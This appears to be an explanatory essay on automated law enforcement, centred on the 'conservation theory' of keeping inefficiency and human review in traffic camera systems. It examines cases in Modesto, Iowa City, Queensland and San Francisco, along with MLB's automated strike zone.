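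A precise rule, plenty of money and several years of testing did not make it easy for Major League Baseball to automate the calling of balls and strikes. The rulebook defines the strike zone as the area over home plate between a point just below the batter's kneecap and the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. A pitch that crosses any part of it is a strike. Wang, Kamino and colleagues found in *Inside Baseball* (2026) that the league began its trials in 2019 and took seven years to settle on a system. For the study, they visited games and umpire camps and interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans.

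The zone the system enforces still differs from the one in the rulebook. Wang and colleagues gave two reasons. First, the rulebook defines the zone but also makes the umpire's judgment final, so umpires had always partly created the zone that players knew. Second, the league had to consider what its cameras could measure, what would be good for business, how stable the game would remain and how teams might exploit the system. It ended up having a human umpire make every call and letting teams appeal for a machine ruling, which is final. In a 2024 league survey, only 8 percent of players and coaches and 23 percent of fans wanted the machine to make every call.

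Wang and colleagues argued that such a system is better thought of as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. This fits the speeding experiment well. If a city installs a program that issues one fine per reading, that is the law drivers there live under, whatever the statute intended. Baseball also shows that people can make these choices openly and revise them when they work badly. But the league writes its own rules and could spend years consulting players and fans. A police department that buys a camera system can't do either as easily.

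Another proposal is to write the law in something close to code, so that no programmer has to translate it later. The Catala project has developed a language for this that partly resembles ordinary prose. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a study that draws many of its examples from European traffic regulations, found that this would solve only some of the problems. Laws that contain numbers often have bizarre, unintended mathematical consequences, and some of these could have gone unnoticed even if the drafters had written the law in pseudo-code, an informal outline of a program. The extra ticket for the driver who slows down for one second is one such consequence. A drafter could write "one ticket for every unbroken stretch" in flawless code and discover the extra ticket only by trying the rule on a real drive.

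## The case for keeping enforcement partly inefficient, 2014 to 2026

A year after the speeding experiment, Shay and three of her co-authors proposed that governments deliberately make automated enforcement less efficient. They wrote *A Conservation Theory of Governance for Automated Law Enforcement* (Conti, Hartzog and colleagues, 2014) for the third We Robot conference, in Miami. According to We Robot's *WeRobot 2014 Conference Videos* (2014), a discussant summarises and criticises each paper at the conference, and then the authors reply. Their discussant on 5 April was Mary Anne Franks, who taught criminal law at the University of Miami. The authors thanked her in the longer version, "Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement", published in the *Michigan State Law Review* in 2015.

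Hartzog told WIRED that making enforcement less efficient sometimes just means putting people back in the loop, according to Technoccult (2014), a blog by the reporter who wrote the story.

### From costly policing to a conservation principle

Hartzog and colleagues began by noting that ordinary law enforcement is expensive, so police catch only some offenders and concentrate on the offences that matter most. They thought legislators had probably assumed this when writing most existing laws. A crude rule with a heavy fine does limited harm if officers rarely apply it and overlook cases where it would be clearly unfair.

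Automation removes most of that cost. The paper opens with the K5, a 300-pound security robot from the company Knightscope that could scan 1,500 number plates a minute for about $6.25 an hour, less than the federal minimum wage. Automation also removes the chance that an officer will see a reason to be lenient. Without those two limits, an unchanged law can produce results like the roughly 500 tickets that strict programs issued for one commute.

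The authors concluded that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should keep or add inefficiency and indeterminacy at another. Inefficiency means the time, labour and cost that limit how often a law is enforced. Indeterminacy means that the input does not fix the result in advance, usually because a person decides. In the 2014 abstract, which the Legal Informatics Blog (2014) reprinted, they asked officials to evaluate the whole system before automating part of it. In 2015 they added that officials should generally preserve both qualities "proportionally".

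In practice, people usually step in after the machine has acted. They review what cameras flag or what software decides, and they handle appeals when penalties are automatic. A reviewer only has to judge the case on the screen, so no one has to list every exception in advance.

The first step of this argument needs more support than the authors gave it. They cited no legislative history, and the assumption must be truer of some laws than of others. Legislators may well have expected most speeding to go unpunished, but they did not write murder statutes hoping that some murderers would escape punishment. The authors acknowledged that few people would choose to tolerate murder, yet they warned strongly against making perfect enforcement a goal.

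### Reviewers, resistance and legal limits

Hartzog and colleagues named three sources of inefficiency. The simplest is human review, because people work more slowly than machines and an agency can afford only so many reviewers.

Countermeasures also make enforcement cost more and succeed less often. Shay and her coauthors described a game in which German activists awarded points to teams that destroyed or removed surveillance cameras, with a bonus for creative techniques. They thought people would resist a faceless machine more readily than a police officer. They did not endorse all resistance, but they wanted officials to avoid banning desirable countermeasures and sometimes to allow them explicitly. A mask, for example, can protect a peaceful protester from facial recognition.

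Countermeasures are the least attractive of the three sources, because a driver who covers a number plate may be more dangerous than one who would never think of it.

The third source is what the authors called governors, technical or legal limits on what a system may do. Police could tap far more telephones than they do, but they must first get authorisation. The public can read such rules and argue about them.

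The authors also argued that some lawbreaking is good for society, and that people who cannot disobey are not really choosing to obey. They cited Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr., who broke laws they considered unjust. King and Gandhi are awkward examples because they broke the law openly and expected arrest. Punishment for every offence would not have surprised them, though a system that made the offence impossible might have stopped them.

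Quiet lawbreaking fits the argument better. Gay sex was a crime in some American states until 2003, and if police had detected every offence, far fewer people could have lived the lives that helped persuade others to change the law. But people rarely run red lights to change traffic law. The argument is a good reason to be careful about which laws to automate, but it is of little use to a city deciding how to run a traffic camera.

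### Modesto and Iowa City

The authors tested the principle on two American cities. In Modesto, California, police officer Steve Silva personally approved every red-light camera ticket. The camera company usually sent him about 40 possible violations each morning, and he spent a few hours checking whether the light was red, whether the car had crossed the line and whether the driver's photograph matched the licence records. He rejected about 20 percent, or roughly eight a day.

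Without Silva, an experienced officer, those eight people might have received tickets that he thought the evidence did not support. Most of his reasons were problems with the evidence, such as a blurred picture, a driver he could not identify or a large vehicle in front of the line. He also dismissed cases that were "just real close", which is nearer to leniency. But he could not see why anyone had run the light. His work is good evidence that human review catches errors and weak cases, but much weaker evidence that it provides the understanding of context the authors wanted.

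Modesto's red-light camera programme ended in 2014, before the article came out. The cameras returned in March 2026, and CBS News' *Red-light cameras return to Modesto after 12-year hiatus* reports that an officer again reviews each event before the city issues a ticket. The fine is $485. The city had a serious reason to bring the cameras back. CBS News' *Red light cameras returning to Modesto after city council approves $3M program* (2025) reported that it had ranked among the three worst cities of its size for fatal and injury crashes over five years.

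Iowa City went much further with a 2013 ordinance that banned automatic traffic cameras, plate readers and drones for traffic enforcement unless an officer or parking attendant was at the scene, witnessed the offence and personally issued the ticket. Hartzog and colleagues wrote that the city had "embraced the conservation theory" by requiring a person at the scene.

The Iowa City council's motives were more practical. Hennigan (2013), in *Iowa City passes what may be unique traffic surveillance law*, reported that the council voted 7-0 for the ban, although four members still wanted red-light cameras. Residents had petitioned for a ban, and passing one avoided a possible legal fight over whether the question had to go to the voters. The city had not yet installed any cameras. The council could reconsider in two years, and one member said he would be the first to bring cameras back.

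The rule is also an odd example of balancing automation with human judgment, because a camera adds very little if an officer has to see the offence and write the ticket on the spot. Iowa City mostly kept its old system, which may be sensible but does not show how to add inefficiency to a new one.

The ordinance also did not stop the city from finding other uses for its cameras. In a letter to a local magazine, Bergus (2024) quoted a memo in which the city attorney said that footage from traffic engineering cameras had helped solve assaults and homicides. Hunter (2024) reported in *IC City Council approves use of license plate readers in parking ramps* that the council voted 4-3 that August to allow plate readers for parking enforcement. A city official expected them to save about an hour of work per parking ramp per day. The council kept limits on storing and selling the data, but the expected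 time savings were enough to make a case for giving up some of the inefficiency.

### Biased officers and trusting reviewers

Keeping people in the process also keeps their prejudices in it. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor whom Hartzog and colleagues quoted at length, argued in 2007 that stereotyping is especially dangerous in policing because officers have so much authority. Police often use a minor traffic offence as a pretext to stop a driver and look for evidence of something else. Joh thought widespread automated enforcement could change this dramatically by removing the need for the stop.

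The authors conceded that anyone applying their principle should be mindful of the advantages of eliminating discretion in some areas, but they did not explain how to identify those areas. One answer is to separate the decision to cancel a ticket from the decision to stop a car. An officer who checks photographs of a number plate has fewer opportunities to discriminate than one who chooses which drivers to pull over, though Silva did see drivers' faces.

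In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019), Joh predicted that the public might object to mass enforcement, and that police might object to losing the traffic stop as a way to investigate other crimes. She also warned of deskilling, in which people lose skills they no longer use because machines do the work. Deskilling is a problem for any plan that relies on human reviewers. Silva had 34 years of police experience, but a successor who has only looked at camera images may know much less about what happens on a road.

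Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when there is reason to doubt it, is another threat to human review. Hartzog and colleagues discussed it and called for procedural safeguards, but they did not say how to protect their own preferred safeguard from it. European legislators have since tried to address the bias. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to understand a system's limits and consider the risk of relying on it too much.

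Queensland, Australia, has used cameras with image-recognition software since 2021 to find drivers who are holding phones or not wearing seatbelts properly. In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments and sent 2.7 million cases to human reviewers, according to Seniors Discount Club's *AI image recognition technology used to detect traffic offences raises privacy concerns*. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reported that the state issued about 114,000 fines after checks by the vendor and the state revenue office.

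About 96 percent of the cases the software sent for review therefore did not end in a fine, so the reviewers were clearly not approving everything. But the totals do not show how many of the fines were mistaken, and automation bias is most likely to matter in doubtful cases. The camera supplier also carries out the first human review, according to a ministerial answer to the Queensland Parliament. The Queensland Audit Office concluded in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) that the transport department still needed to assess how complete and effective its safeguards were, including human review.

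Queensland also shows why "proportionally" is hard to apply. People looked at only about 1.3 percent of what the software assessed, so by that measure the system is almost completely automated. Yet reviewers and officials dropped a far larger share of flagged cases than Silva did in Modesto. The authors did not specify which measure to use, and wrote only that the right allocation depends on context and that the theory needs refinement in specific circumstances.

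Inefficiency and indeterminacy can also move in opposite directions. A city could require drivers to fill in a 30-page form to appeal, which would add inefficiency but no mercy. It could also cancel every second ticket at random, which would be unpredictable but take little effort, and be no fairer. "Conservation" suggests a quantity like energy that engineers can measure before and after a change, but the principle has no such quantity. It works better as a checklist for a city to state who can still stop a bad penalty at each stage.

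### What inefficiency costs on the road

Hartzog and colleagues discussed money and police bias as drawbacks of their approach. They acknowledged that better enforcement should in theory reduce crime, but they did not estimate how many crashes a less efficient system would fail to prevent, which is a serious omission in the case of traffic cameras.

San Francisco began operating speed cameras at 33 locations in March 2025. The share of drivers going at least 10 miles per hour over the limit at those locations fell from 11 percent to 2 percent, according to the city transport agency SFMTA's *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79% at Speed Safety Camera* (2026). In Oakland, 85 percent of vehicles on one road traveled at or below 57 miles per hour in 2024, and at or below 47 in 2026, according to the city's *Oakland speed cameras significantly slow drivers down, report finds* (2026).

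There is also evidence on crashes, which matters because lower speeds do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. The Miami Herald (2026) interviewed a researcher whose team found that fatal crashes at junctions with traffic lights increased after large American cities switched off their red-light cameras. The City of San José cited a 39 percent drop in injury crashes at Chicago's camera intersections between 2005 and 2023, but a simple comparison over 18 years also reflects many other changes. There is less evidence for newer kinds of camera. Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that an audit in Victoria, Australia, could not determine whether AI phone and seatbelt cameras had made the roads safer.

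San Francisco is also a good test of the conservation principle, because its system limits enforcement in several ways. Staff must visually confirm every violation. If SFMTA does not issue a notice within 14 days, it must dismiss the case and destroy the photographs. The agency said in *Our Speed Cameras are Working* (2025) that it sent fewer warnings than there were speeding events in June and July 2025 because of a shortage of review staff and a more cautious software update.

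San Francisco still sent 149,506 warnings in July. If Silva's "few hours" for 40 cases meant three, reviewing that many at his pace would have taken about 70 full-time reviewers. The city's review is simpler because its cameras do not photograph drivers' faces, but its reviewers presumably have much less time per case.

Speeding still fell while the system was missing many offences, and by September 2025 the agency measured an average drop of 72 percent at 15 of the locations. This is some of the best evidence for the authors' view that a useful system does not have to catch everyone. Drivers respond to the chance of a ticket, and few could have known that the reviewers were behind. But the agency improved the cameras, which then caught a larger share of speeders, rather than treating the missed cases as a valuable safeguard. It said the improvement was part of the reason citations rose in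 early 2026 even as speeding continued to decline.

### Changing the law instead

If automation makes an old penalty too harsh, legislators could lower the penalty. Hartzog and colleagues answered this only briefly, suggesting that inefficiency might avoid the need to set "principles of forgiveness in stone". Yet San Francisco's programme has a fixed rule of this kind, sending notices only to drivers going at least 11 miles per hour over the limit. Every driver can know that rule, which seems fairer than letting enforcement depend on how many reviewers are working that week.

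California has also changed its red-light camera penalties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated traffic enforcement system programs* (2025) describes a bill to create an alternative camera programme. The bill became law. According to the Manteca Bulletin, a local newspaper, it caps the fine at $100, makes it a civil penalty and holds the car's registered owner responsible instead of the driver. Manteca issued 9,824 red-light tickets in 2025. At $490 each, they cost drivers about $4.8 million, of which the city received almost $900,000. If each ticket had been $100, drivers would have paid $982,400, all of which the city would have kept.

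The lower fine directly addresses the mismatch at the start of the argument, since the old amount was set for drivers whom police rarely caught and cameras catch drivers often. But the new law also makes further automation easier. Because the owner is now responsible, a reviewer no longer has to identify the driver, and failure to do so was one of Silva's grounds for rejecting a ticket. The local government runs the appeal hearings and also keeps the money from the fines. A lower fine limits the damage from a wrong ticket, but someone still has to cancel the ticket, so lowering the fine does not fully satisfy the conservation principle.

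### Machines that are hard to predict

Shay gave an invited talk, "Automated Law Enforcement", at the Morals & Machines conference in Munich on 25 May 2023. More than 600 people attended in person. Cooper Union's *Dr. Lisa Shay, Associate Dean for Educational Innovation presented at the 2023* (2023) described the talk as a summary of her research since 2012. Her publication list at Cooper Union includes nothing later on automated enforcement.

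By then Queensland's cameras had been using machine learning for nearly two years. Such systems do not fit the 2015 article's premise, in which Hartzog and colleagues called automated systems "completely predictable" because they always react to the same input in the same way. That fairly describes a program that compares a speed with a limit. An image-recognition system may also give the same answer every time for the same photograph, but nobody can predict from its code how it will classify a new one. It might classify a shadow across a driver's lap as a phone. Many generative AI systems also choose their output partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

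Software updates also make enforcement unpredictable. After San Francisco changed its software in the summer of 2025, the system screened cases more conservatively, so the same driving could lead to a warning one week and nothing in another.

This weakens the authors' contrast between determinate machines and indeterminate people, but it does not make human review less necessary. The authors valued decisions that could change in response to a reason, such as a driver's good excuse. An unpredictable error caused by a shadow is not a response to a reason, so it does not help that driver.

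The harder challenge is that machines have become much better at processing the reasons people give for breaking a law. In 2015 Shay and her co-authors could point out that IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer, had trouble with slang. Current language models can identify from a driver's written appeal that a passenger was bleeding and compare the story with hospital records. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* discusses a prediction by the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett that computers will eventually issue individual instructions for complying with the law in a particular situation. Such a system could notify a driver in advance that speeding to the hospital was permitted, but it would need information about who was in the car and what was wrong with them.

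Hartzog and colleagues had allowed for some of this, writing that machines had a limited capacity for such distinctions "for the time being". They also argued that, however capable the machine, it neither gains from a just law nor suffers from an unjust one, whereas people live under the laws they interpret. A driver may reasonably want the final decision made by someone who could get the same ticket.
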